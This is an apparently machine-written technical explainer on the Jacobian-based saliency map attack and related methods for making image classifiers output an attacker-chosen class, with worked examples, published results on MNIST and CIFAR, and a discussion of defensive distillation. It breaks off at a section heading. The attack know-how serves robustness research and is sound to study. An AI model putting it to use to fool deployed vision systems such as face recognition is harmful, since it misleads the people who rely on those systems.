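# Adversarial saliency scores and the choice of target class in targeted attacks on image classifiers

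## What does a targeted attack on an image classifier try to do?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually so slightly that a person would still see the original. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave an early demonstration. They made barely visible changes to photographs that a neural network had labelled correctly, until the network labelled every one an ostrich.

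To make the network label a picture "ostrich", the attacker has to find pixels that, when changed, make that label more likely. An adversarial saliency score rates each pixel, or pair of pixels, by how much changing it would help. The choice of target class also matters, because some classes are much harder to reach than others from the same picture.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Most of the work discussed here scales them to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers and ends with one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax function, turns the logits Z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

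p(class j) = exp(Z_j) / (exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + … )

Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox on a photograph. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for fox. The network classifies the photograph as cat, so cat is the source class, meaning the class that the classifier gives the unaltered image.

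An attacker whose target class is "dog" must close a gap of two between the cat and dog logits. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all three introduces a common factor that cancels in the division. The attacker can raise the dog logit, lower the cat logit or do both, but must also keep the fox logit below the dog logit.

### The targeted problem and the untargeted one

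Write x for the image, δ for the change made to it and t for the target class. The targeted problem is then:

find the smallest δ such that the classifier gives x + δ the class t, with every pixel of x + δ still between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem in this form, and most later attacks start from it. It generally can't be solved exactly, because a neural network's output depends on the pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement that the network output class t with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of δ and the network's loss for class t (a measure of how far the network is from classifying the image as t), and searched for a weight that produced an image classified as t.

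The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced their networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a well-known attack of this kind, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. If D(x, t) is the size of the smallest change that makes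 the classifier assign x to class t, the untargeted distance is the minimum of D(x, t) over all t other than the source class. This distance is never larger than the distance to a particular target, and it does not show how far away classes other than the nearest one are.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks matters in practice. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition systems. A wearer who only wants to avoid being recognized can use an untargeted attack, but one who wants to pass as a particular person needs a targeted one.

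*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that gets the target label, even a meaningless pattern of speckles, and "source/target misclassification" for altering a given image. Most later authors call the second kind targeted, and this report does too. The starting class can be either the one the network gives or the correct one. Carlini and Wagner exclude the correct label when they pick targets. As they point out, this means that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest wrong class needs no change for 20% of images. For their ImageNet tests, they kept only images that the network already classified correctly.

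### Measuring the size of the change

Researchers use three measures to decide which change is smallest. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Change A adds 0.3 to the second pixel and takes 0.4 from the third. Change B adds 0.2 to each of the first three pixels and takes 0.2 from the last.

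| | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A: (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Change B: (+0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A is the smaller change by L0 but the larger by the other two measures. Because the measures can disagree like this, comparisons between attacks only make sense when they use the same one. For colour images, L0 itself can be counted in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas the attack of Papernot and colleagues counts each colour value separately, so one pixel can count as three changes.

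None of these distance measures matches human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, doubt that keeping changes small matters much for security, since a machine cannot tell a lightly altered input from a heavily altered one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that limits on the size of the change match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They add that a classifier that fails within these limits will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

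A success rate means very little, though, without a limit on how much of the image the attacker can change. An attacker free to change everything could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Papernot and colleagues report that 97.10% of their targeted attacks on handwritten digits succeeded while changing at most 14.5% of the pixels, which works out at 112 of 784. Carlini and Wagner report 100% on the same kind of digits, but they counted a success "no matter how much change was required". The gap between 97% and 100% therefore can't show which attack is better. Judging that requires comparing how many pixels each attack changed.

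The cap that Papernot and colleagues chose is close to the level of alteration beyond which they found that people misread digits much more often. Their 184 participants read about 90% of altered digits correctly when no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, but only 71% when more had changed. A separate group read 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the size limit, and extending the plot until the attack reaches 100%. For attacks with no limit, they advise reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same kind of curve because results at a few chosen limits can misrepresent how an attack or a classifier behaves. For a perfect attack, the curve would show the share of images whose D(x, t) falls within each limit. Real attacks seldom find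 the smallest perturbation that works, so their curves can fall below the true one and their measured distances can be too large. A failed attack on a target therefore does not prove that the target is unreachable.

### The Jacobian

To choose pixels sensibly, the attacker wants to know how each pixel affects each class's score. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which that class's score changes as that pixel gets brighter and all other pixels stay fixed. Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative and write it with pixels as rows.

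For the cat photograph and the four-pixel image above, the table of logit derivatives might look like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Fox | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The entry of −3.0 means that brightening pixel 2 slightly lowers the cat logit by about three times as much. Multiplying each row's entries by the proposed pixel changes and adding the products to the current logit gives an estimate of the new logit. Change A takes cat from 4 to 2.3, dog from 2 to 3.0 and fox from 1 to 1.25, so the network now classifies the image as "dog", with a probability of about 60%. Change B alters all four pixels and leaves cat ahead, 3.88 to 2.38. Changing pixel 4 doesn't help the attacker because it raises all three logits equally.

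Training a network also uses derivatives, but those measure how a single error value changes with the network's weights. The Jacobian measures how each class score separately changes with each input pixel, so the attacker can see which other classes' scores rise along with the target's when a pixel changes.

The estimate is accurate only if the rates stay constant as the pixels change, and they don't always. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network with two inputs to compute the logical AND. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95, while near an input of 0 the output hardly changed. The rates can be steadier in larger networks. Carlini and Wagner measured the target's logit along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, and found it close to linear,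 with a correlation above 0.9. Even so, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time usually recomputes the table as it goes.

### What the attacker can see

Computing the Jacobian exactly requires the network's architecture and weights. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "white-box" for an attacker who has both. NIST's definition also requires the training data, so the attack of Papernot and colleagues, which needs the weights but not the training data, would be gray-box under NIST's terms. The label makes no difference to the attack, because either attacker can compute the whole Jacobian.

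A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. If the system returns class scores, the attacker can still estimate the Jacobian, for instance by changing one pixel slightly and measuring how every score changes, which gives an estimate of one column. This takes one query per pixel, which is manageable for a small grey digit but very demanding for a large photograph. NIST identifies the number of queries as the main difficulty in this setting and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. If the system returns only the top label, small changes to the image usually don't affect the output, so attackers instead search along the boundary where the label changes.

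The remaining option is to use a surrogate model. The attacker trains or borrows a network they can inspect, builds the perturbation on it, and hopes that it also works on the target network. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that this sometimes happens. Perturbations built for one small digit network made an even smaller one misclassify 20.3% of the altered images, while those built for the smaller network made the larger one misclassify 6.6%. These rates count any error, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the second network outputs the attacker's chosen class.

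Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise testing a defence against an attacker with full knowledge, because a classifier that withstands this attacker will also withstand weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold. Most measurements of how target classes differ come from this white-box setting.

### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use four labelled image datasets. The last column gives the number of class pairs, each consisting of one source class and one target class.

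| Dataset | Content | Input size | Classes | Class pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28×28 (784 numbers) | 10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 32×32×3 (3,072 numbers) | 10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small colour photographs | 32×32×3 (3,072 numbers) | 100 | 9,900 |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs | Varies by network; 299×299×3 (268,203 numbers) for Inception v3 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

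The Jacobian has 7,840 entries for an MNIST classifier and about 268 million for Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, so a method that works on digits may be too computationally demanding for photographs. Raw perturbation sizes also can't be compared directly between datasets. Carlini and Wagner note that changing an ImageNet label took about ten times as many pixels as changing an MNIST label, but an ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels, so the share changed was much smaller.

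Even with the full table, the attacker must still decide which pixels to change and which class to target. In the example, brightening pixel 2 raises the classifier's output for dog and lowers it for cat, but also raises it for fox. An adversarial saliency score reduces a pixel's column in the table to one number. On ImageNet, each picture has 999 possible target classes.

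## How does an adversarial saliency score rank pixels?

The adversarial saliency score grew out of a method for explaining what a classifier responds to. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took one class, usually the one the network gave the image, and computed how fast its score changed with each pixel. They displayed the absolute values as an image, which they called a class saliency map. For colour images, they kept the largest of each pixel's three values. They expected pixels with large values to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their training labels did not include object locations.

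Researchers still make explanatory maps in a similar way. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) scores each pixel by the largest absolute derivative of a single class logit at that pixel. It also includes maps of a hummingbird photograph for classes other than hummingbird.

Simonyan and colleagues point out that large derivatives mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. This is close to what an attacker wants to know, but even a map drawn for the target class doesn't show whether to brighten or darken a pixel. In the cat photograph from the previous section, the derivatives of the dog logit are 1.0 for pixel 1 and −1.0 for pixel 3, so both pixels get the same value on a dog map, although the attacker would have to brighten pixel 1 and darken pixel 3. The map also doesn't show how a pixel affects the cat and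 fox logits, which the dog logit has to exceed. Papernot and colleagues added this missing information and called the result an adversarial saliency map.

### The score for a single pixel

For a given pixel, let α be the derivative of the target class's score, and let β be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. If the attacker plans to brighten pixels, the adversarial saliency score is:

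score for brightening = α × |β| if α is positive and β is negative, and 0 otherwise

If the attacker plans to darken pixels, the signs swap:

score for darkening = |α| × β if α is negative and β is positive, and 0 otherwise

With dog as the target, the four pixels of the cat photograph score as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (dog) | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
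| β (cat plus fox) | 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Score for brightening | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for darkening | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Based on the scores, an attacker should brighten pixel 2 and darken pixel 3. Change A in the previous section did this, and it switched the classifier's label from cat to dog.

The formula multiplies two effects, so a pixel scores above zero only if it both raises the target class and lowers the other classes in total. Papernot and colleagues describe the requirement more loosely, saying that high-scoring pixels will "increase the target class, or decrease other classes significantly, or both", and Serban and colleagues repeat the "or both" in their survey. Brightening pixel 1 raises the dog logit by 1.0 per unit, but it raises the cat logit by as much as it lowers the fox logit, so β and the score are both zero. The pixel would still help the attacker, since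 the dog logit gains 0.5 per unit on the cat logit.

The two conditions are separate tests because Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the logits, and raising one class's logit does not automatically lower the others.

Multiplying also favours pixels that have both effects to a reasonable degree. A pixel with α = 4 and β = −4 scores 16, while one with α = 7 and β = −1 scores only 7. Adding the magnitudes instead would give both pixels a score of 8.

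The formula does not include how much a pixel's brightness can still change. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, while a black pixel can rise by 1, but the two get the same score if their derivatives are the same. This matters less for handwritten digits, which are mostly black images, than it would for photographs.

### Why the attack scores pairs

Applied to one pixel at a time, the two tests exclude too much. Suppose four other pixels, a to d, have these derivatives:

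| Pixel | Target | Source | Third class | α | β | Score for brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| b | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 1 | −4 | −1 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| d | −0.5 | −5 | −1 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |

Pixel b raises the target class fastest, but it scores zero because it raises the source class slightly more than it lowers the third class. Pixel d lowers the source class fastest, but it also scores zero because it slightly lowers the target class.

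The attack therefore scores two pixels together. It adds their α values, adds their β values, and applies the same tests and multiplication to the sums.

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 4 | −7.5 | 30 |
| b, c | 5 | −4.5 | 22.5 |
| a, d | 2.5 | −8.5 | 21.25 |
| b, d | 3.5 | −5.5 | 19.25 |
| a, b | 7 | −2 | 14 |
| c, d | 0.5 | −11 | 5.5 |

All six pairs now pass. Pixels b and d score 19.25 together, although each scores zero alone, because d's large negative β outweighs b's small positive one and b's large positive α outweighs d's small negative one. They score higher than the pair a and b, which contains the highest-scoring single pixel.

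The highest-scoring pair, a and c, consists of the two pixels that also score highest individually, so scoring pixels one at a time would have selected the same two first. Once the attack has used a and c, only b and d remain. If their derivatives haven't changed much, neither would qualify under a single-pixel rule, but the pair rule can still select them together.

In a similar example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has an α of 5 and a β of 0.1, and the other has an α of −0.5 and a β of −6. Neither pixel passes alone, but together they have an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9, for a score of 26.55. Papernot and colleagues say that very few single pixels would meet both conditions. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, agree that the single-pixel test is "overly strict". They attribute this to β, the sum over all the other classes, which often has the wrong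 sign.

Larger groups would make it even easier for one pixel to compensate for another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A digit with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. Inception v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input numbers, has about 36 billion pairs. Serban and colleagues identify the amount of computation needed for large images as an important limitation of the attack.

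Every pair's α and β come from adding two columns of the same Jacobian, so scoring the pairs doesn't require running the network on each of them. However, the score doesn't account for cases where brightening one pixel changes the effect of the other.

The attack selects pixels in pairs, though published descriptions can suggest that it works on single pixels. Carlini and Wagner first summarise it as picking pixels one at a time, then define the score for pairs. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, gives the single-pixel formula, with a footnote explaining that both the original paper and the code select pairs.

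### The attack step by step

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, repeats this choice until the classifier gives the target class. To brighten pixels, it works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search, and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1, the brightest value.
4. Remove both pixels from the search.
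5. Classify the new image. Stop if the result is the target class, if the attack has reached its pixel limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the altered image.

The darkening version uses the other score and sets the pixels to 0.

Each round uses two pixels, so the limit of 112 pixels in the digit experiments allows up to 56 rounds. The attack can stop much earlier if no remaining pair has a positive α and a negative β.

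Papernot and colleagues moved pixels all the way to the extreme because they wanted to change as few as possible, and smaller steps altered more pixels. Smaller steps can, however, reduce the Euclidean (L2) distance from the original image. Wiyatno and Xu measured this trade-off on MNIST with a variant that considers every class as a possible target, can both brighten and darken pixels, and stops at any wrong label. Full steps changed 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and no pixel allowed to move by more than 0.5, the variant changed 31.5 pixels, but the L2 distance fell to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%.

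Full steps also mean that JSMA can't undo a choice. A pixel leaves the search as soon as it reaches the extreme value, so it stays white even if later changes make it useless or harmful to the attack. Papernot and colleagues call the procedure a best-first search "without backtracking". It is also greedy, taking the pair that looks best now without considering which pairs would work well together several rounds later. JSMA doesn't compare the target's score before and after each step either, so it keeps changes that set the attack back.

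Such setbacks can happen because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, while the attack makes a large one. Suppose brightening a black pixel initially raises the target's logit at a rate of 3, but the rate falls steadily and reaches −1 by the time the pixel is white. The initial derivative predicts a gain of 3, but the average rate is 1, so the actual gain is 1.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds this kind of error. If the derivative for a grey pixel changes by at most λ per unit of brightness, the effect of a full-size change differs from the predicted effect by at most λ/2. In the example, λ is 4 and the error is 2, which equals the bound. For a colour pixel with three values, the bound is three times as large.

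The same paper measured how well derivatives predict the effects of full-size changes. Its attack is untargeted, so it looked at the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was between 0.10 and 0.28. On five ImageNet classifiers, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. JSMA uses only the ranking of pixels, but the rank correlation on ImageNet was also low, at 0.06 to 0.12. These measurements come from partway through a search, when many of the easy gains may already be gone, and they don't use JSMA's own score. They still give reason to doubt that the top-ranked pixel is usually the best one to change in a large photograph.

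Derivatives were a much better guide to which altered pixels the attack could restore with little loss of progress. The rank correlation on ImageNet was 0.43 for the standard network and 0.63 to 0.65 for four networks trained to resist attacks. JSMA cannot use this information because it never restores a pixel. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* alters a fixed number of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It keeps a swap only if running the network shows that the attack has come closer to success. Accepting every swap instead raised the share of images that withstood the attack by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

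### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early network design for reading handwritten digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They started with ten images, one of each digit, and didn't limit how many pixels the attack could alter. Whether it brightened or darkened pixels, the attack could make the network classify each image as any of the nine wrong digits.

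For the main experiment, they took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and attacked every image once for each of the nine wrong digits. All 270,000 attempts brightened pixels within the 14.5% limit.

| Source of the images | Success rate | Pixels changed, successful attempts | Pixels changed, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
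| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Overall | 97.10% | 4.02% | 4.44% |

The average successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels in 16 rounds, and each attack took less than a second. The network was no harder to fool on its training images than on new ones. Raising the pixel limit above 14.5% added little to the success rate, so most of the failed attacks probably wouldn't have succeeded with just a few more pixels. The success rate also varied widely between class pairs.

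Later work only weakly confirms the 4% figure. Wiyatno and colleagues ran the brightening attack on another MNIST network and altered an average of 34.8 pixels, or 4.4%, which they took as support for the original result. But they counted only the easiest target for each image, which should give a much lower number than the original 32 pixels, an average over successful attacks on all nine targets. A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Wiyatno and Xu, had counted the same way and needed only 17.9 pixels on a network that they had trained to reproduce another network's outputs. The two later results differ by a factor of almost two, and neither is directly comparable to the 2015 result.

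Darkening pixels worked less well than brightening them. Papernot and colleagues reached the target in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. They suggest that erasing parts of a digit removes information that the network needs to recognise anything. A simpler reason may be that the background is black, which leaves the attack few bright pixels to darken. The successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than with brightening, but this average excludes the many failures, so it doesn't show that darkening needs fewer changes. Darkening can be enough when the attacker can choose the easiest target and change any number of pixels. Under those conditions, Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on every MNIST image, altering 16.9 pixels on average.

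To check that the score picks out pixels related to the target class, Papernot and colleagues also ran the brightening attack on a completely black image, once for each digit. The image contained no source digit, so the score had selected every white pixel in the result. The images made for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled those digits. The other six were harder to recognise, but the network still assigned them to the intended classes. The score therefore captures some of the shape that people associate with a digit, but the network also assigns digit classes to patterns that don't look like digits.

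### How people read the altered digits

An attack on a digit is useful only if people still read the original digit. Papernot and colleagues tested this with 349 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. The paper describes groups of 74, 184 and 203 people, which add up to 461 rather than 349, so some participants may have taken more than one test.

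The group of 184 saw 1,707 images in which the attack had turned different numbers of pixels white. They misread digits much more often when more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed. That threshold equals 112 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiment, so it may reflect where the researchers divided their images rather than a sudden change in human perception. The average successful attack changed 32 pixels, well below the threshold.

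The 203 participants in the last test saw 5,355 images with pixels changed by different amounts. When the attack brightened or darkened pixels by no more than 0.7, participants read the digits about as well as unaltered ones. With full steps, their accuracy was 90% for brightening and 90.5% for darkening. An attacker who wants the digit to stay readable might therefore prefer smaller steps, though these require changing more pixels.

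The 14.29% threshold is also unlikely to carry over to other kinds of images. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested how well several measures of image change match human perception, and found that none of the standard distances, including the number of altered pixels, did. Counting pixels ignores where they are, and a few white dots that close the gap in a 3 could matter more to a reader than many dots in a corner.

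Papernot and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", because they asked people which digit they saw, not whether anything looked wrong. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 participants looked at one altered digit at a time, next to ten ordinary digits, and had to choose which digit it resembled other than the original. Of the participants, 89% picked the network's wrong answer more often than chance, and 73% of the 100 images led people to pick it more often than chance. People can thus read the original digit correctly and still see traces of the target class in the added pixels, which fits with the recognisable digits that the attack drew on a black image.

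Software can also detect the changes. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and the total was always higher for altered digits than for unaltered ones. They caution that there is no particular reason to expect this check to work reliably on other kinds of data.

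## How should the score weigh the classes that compete with the target?

JSMA's score uses β, the sum of the derivatives of all the classes other than the target, which counts each of these rival classes equally. But the attacker doesn't need to lower every rival, because the classifier outputs the target class as soon as its logit exceeds the largest rival logit. Rivals with low logits rarely prevent this. Several later scores therefore give the rivals different weights.

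### Scoring probabilities instead of logits

The score can use the derivatives of the softmax probabilities F instead of those of the logits Z. Papernot and colleagues defined the score with F, but their code used the logits because the softmax led to extreme derivative values and poorer results. Carlini and Wagner call the attack JSMA-Z when it uses logits and JSMA-F when it uses probabilities.

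Probabilities sum to 1, so a pixel that raises the target's probability must lower the rivals' probabilities by the same amount in total. That means β = −α, and the score for brightening a pixel becomes:

α × |β| = α² if α is positive, and 0 otherwise

The two sign tests reduce to one, and the score ranks pixels by the target's derivative alone. The search over pairs also becomes unnecessary, because a pair's α is the sum of its two pixels' α values. The best pair is always the two pixels with the largest α.

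The rivals still count, because the target's probability depends on their logits. Write Z_j′ for the derivative of class j's logit with respect to the pixel. The softmax formula gives log F_t = Z_t − log(exp(Z_1) + exp(Z_2) + …), and differentiating both sides gives:

F_t′ / F_t = Z_t′ − (F_1 × Z_1′ + F_2 × Z_2′ + …)

The part in brackets is the average of all the logit derivatives, weighted by probability. Multiplying both sides by F_t gives the derivative that the attack uses:

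F_t′ = F_t × (Z_t′ − weighted average)

The factor F_t is the same for every pixel, so only the difference in brackets affects the ranking. This difference also equals the sum, over all rivals, of the rate at which the target gains on each rival multiplied by that rival's probability. In the cat photograph, brightening pixel 2 makes dog gain on cat at a rate of 5.0 and on fox at a rate of 0.5. With cat at 84% and fox at 4%, the total is about 4.2, and nearly all of it comes from cat.

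### What goes wrong with logits

The logit score can differ between two classifiers that output the same probabilities. Suppose brightening a pixel changes the target's logit at a rate of 2 and each of two rival logits at a rate of −1. Then α is 2, β is −2 and the score is 4. In a second network, the rates for the same pixel are 3, 0 and 0, each higher by 1. Adding the same amount to every logit cancels in the softmax, so brightening the pixel changes the probabilities in the same way in both networks. But β is now 0, so the score is 0 and JSMA would not select the pixel. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favour either network.

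This problem comes from multiplying α and β. Subtracting the rivals' average derivative from the target's would give 3 for both networks.

Another problem is that the logit score gives a class with no chance of being predicted as much weight as the leading rival. Carlini and Wagner point out that if the smallest logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, whereas a fall in the largest logit from 10 to 0 changes the output enormously. Yet if changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the logit score rejects the pixel. They find it "perhaps surprising" that the logit version works at all on ordinary networks.

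The logit score can also favour a pixel that lowers the target's probability. Suppose a fifth pixel in the cat photograph changes the cat logit at a rate of 3, dog at 1 and fox at −6. With dog as the target, α is 1 and β is −3, so the score is 3.0, the same as for pixel 2. But brightening this pixel raises the cat logit three times as fast as the dog logit, and dog's probability falls.

### Which version changes fewer pixels

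Carlini and Wagner ran the logit and probability versions on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a random wrong class as the target and no limit on the number of changes. Every attempt succeeded. On MNIST, the logit version changed 56 pixels on average and the probability version 45. On CIFAR-10, the logit version changed fewer, 58 compared with 110. On each dataset, the same version also changed fewer pixels for the easiest and the hardest target classes.

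The CIFAR-10 figures could count either whole pixels or separate colour values. Carlini and Wagner write that they evaluated JSMA both ways, but they don't specify which count these averages use. A count of 58 would be 5.7% of the 1,024 pixels or 1.9% of the 3,072 colour values. The comparison between the two versions probably still holds, since both figures appear in the same column, but neither can safely be compared with CIFAR-10 results from other papers.

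Wiyatno and Xu found a much larger advantage for probabilities than Carlini and Wagner did, and found it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With each image's easiest target, Wiyatno and Xu's brightening attack changed an average of 17.9 values on MNIST using probabilities and 52.0 using logits. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 using probabilities and 42.2 using logits. Carlini and Wagner's averages for the easiest target were 17 using probabilities and 20 using logits on MNIST, and 25 using probabilities and 20 using logits on CIFAR-10. The two teams' MNIST results nearly match for probabilities but not for logits.

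Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Overfitting may have contributed, since Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was 98% accurate on its training images but only 80% accurate on new ones. Overfitted networks tend to be overconfident. When a network assigns nearly all the probability to another class, the target's probability and its derivatives are tiny, so rounding errors can disturb the ranking.

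### Why both versions failed on distilled networks

Defensive distillation shows this problem in its extreme form. Papernot and co-authors proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defender trains a first network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. This network labels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. The defender trains a second network with the same architecture on those labels, again at temperature T, and sets T back to 1 for normal use.

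*Distillation as a Defense* argued that a higher temperature T makes the network less sensitive to its input, because for given logits the entries of the Jacobian shrink as T grows. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that distillation reduced JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 97% to 0.45%.

However, the network learns logits about T times as large during training, so that its probabilities are still confident after the division by T. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. In normal use the logits aren't divided by T, so the softmax becomes extremely confident. If the gap between cat and dog grows from 2 to 200, dog's probability relative to cat's is e^−200, or about 10^−87. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, along with the derivative.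 Every pixel then has a score of zero, so the probability version can't rank them. Carlini and Wagner learned from the defence's developers that they had used this version of JSMA in their tests.

Carlini and Wagner report that the logit version also fails, but for a different reason. Its derivatives don't vanish, but unlikely classes contribute fully to β, and they argue that larger logits magnify this flaw. Larger logits alone can't explain the failure, though. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 and every score by 10,000, which leaves the signs and the ranking unchanged, so distillation would have to alter the network in some other way as well.

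Wiyatno and Xu's results also count against the explanation. On their network distilled at T = 100, the brightening attack succeeded on every MNIST image when it used logits, but on only 0.1% of the images when it used probabilities. The logit version needed an average of 37.1 changes, fewer than the 52.0 it needed on their network distilled at T = 1. Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target, so the logit version may still have failed on harder targets, but Carlini and Wagner report that all previous attacks failed.

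The probability version is easy to repair. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before applying the softmax to bring the derivatives back to a usable size. They also replaced the product with α − β and chose one pixel at a time. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images on a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, with 45 pixels. They caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

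They attribute a slight improvement to α − β. With probabilities, however, this score equals 2α, so it gives the same ranking as the product whenever some pixel has a positive α. Any gain must come from rounding or from cases where no pixel passes the sign test, since the original attack then stops and the new one continues. The derivation also explains why choosing single pixels did not reduce their accuracy.

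The repaired attack works because it applies the softmax after dividing the logits. Wiyatno and colleagues describe it as a variant of the logit version with divided logits, but dividing the logits would not change that version's ranking.

The 0.45% therefore came from a breakdown in the attack's arithmetic and was not evidence that other classes had become harder to reach. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) calls this effect gradient masking and reports that simpler, older attacks than Carlini and Wagner's also get past the defence.

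Carlini and Wagner confirmed the point with a separate attack that minimises the L2 distance. It succeeded on every image, and on MNIST the distance it needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). They conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average L2 distance for a random target from 0.33 to 0.60, though part of the increase may be due to their attack working less well on the distilled network.

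### Weighting rivals by their probability

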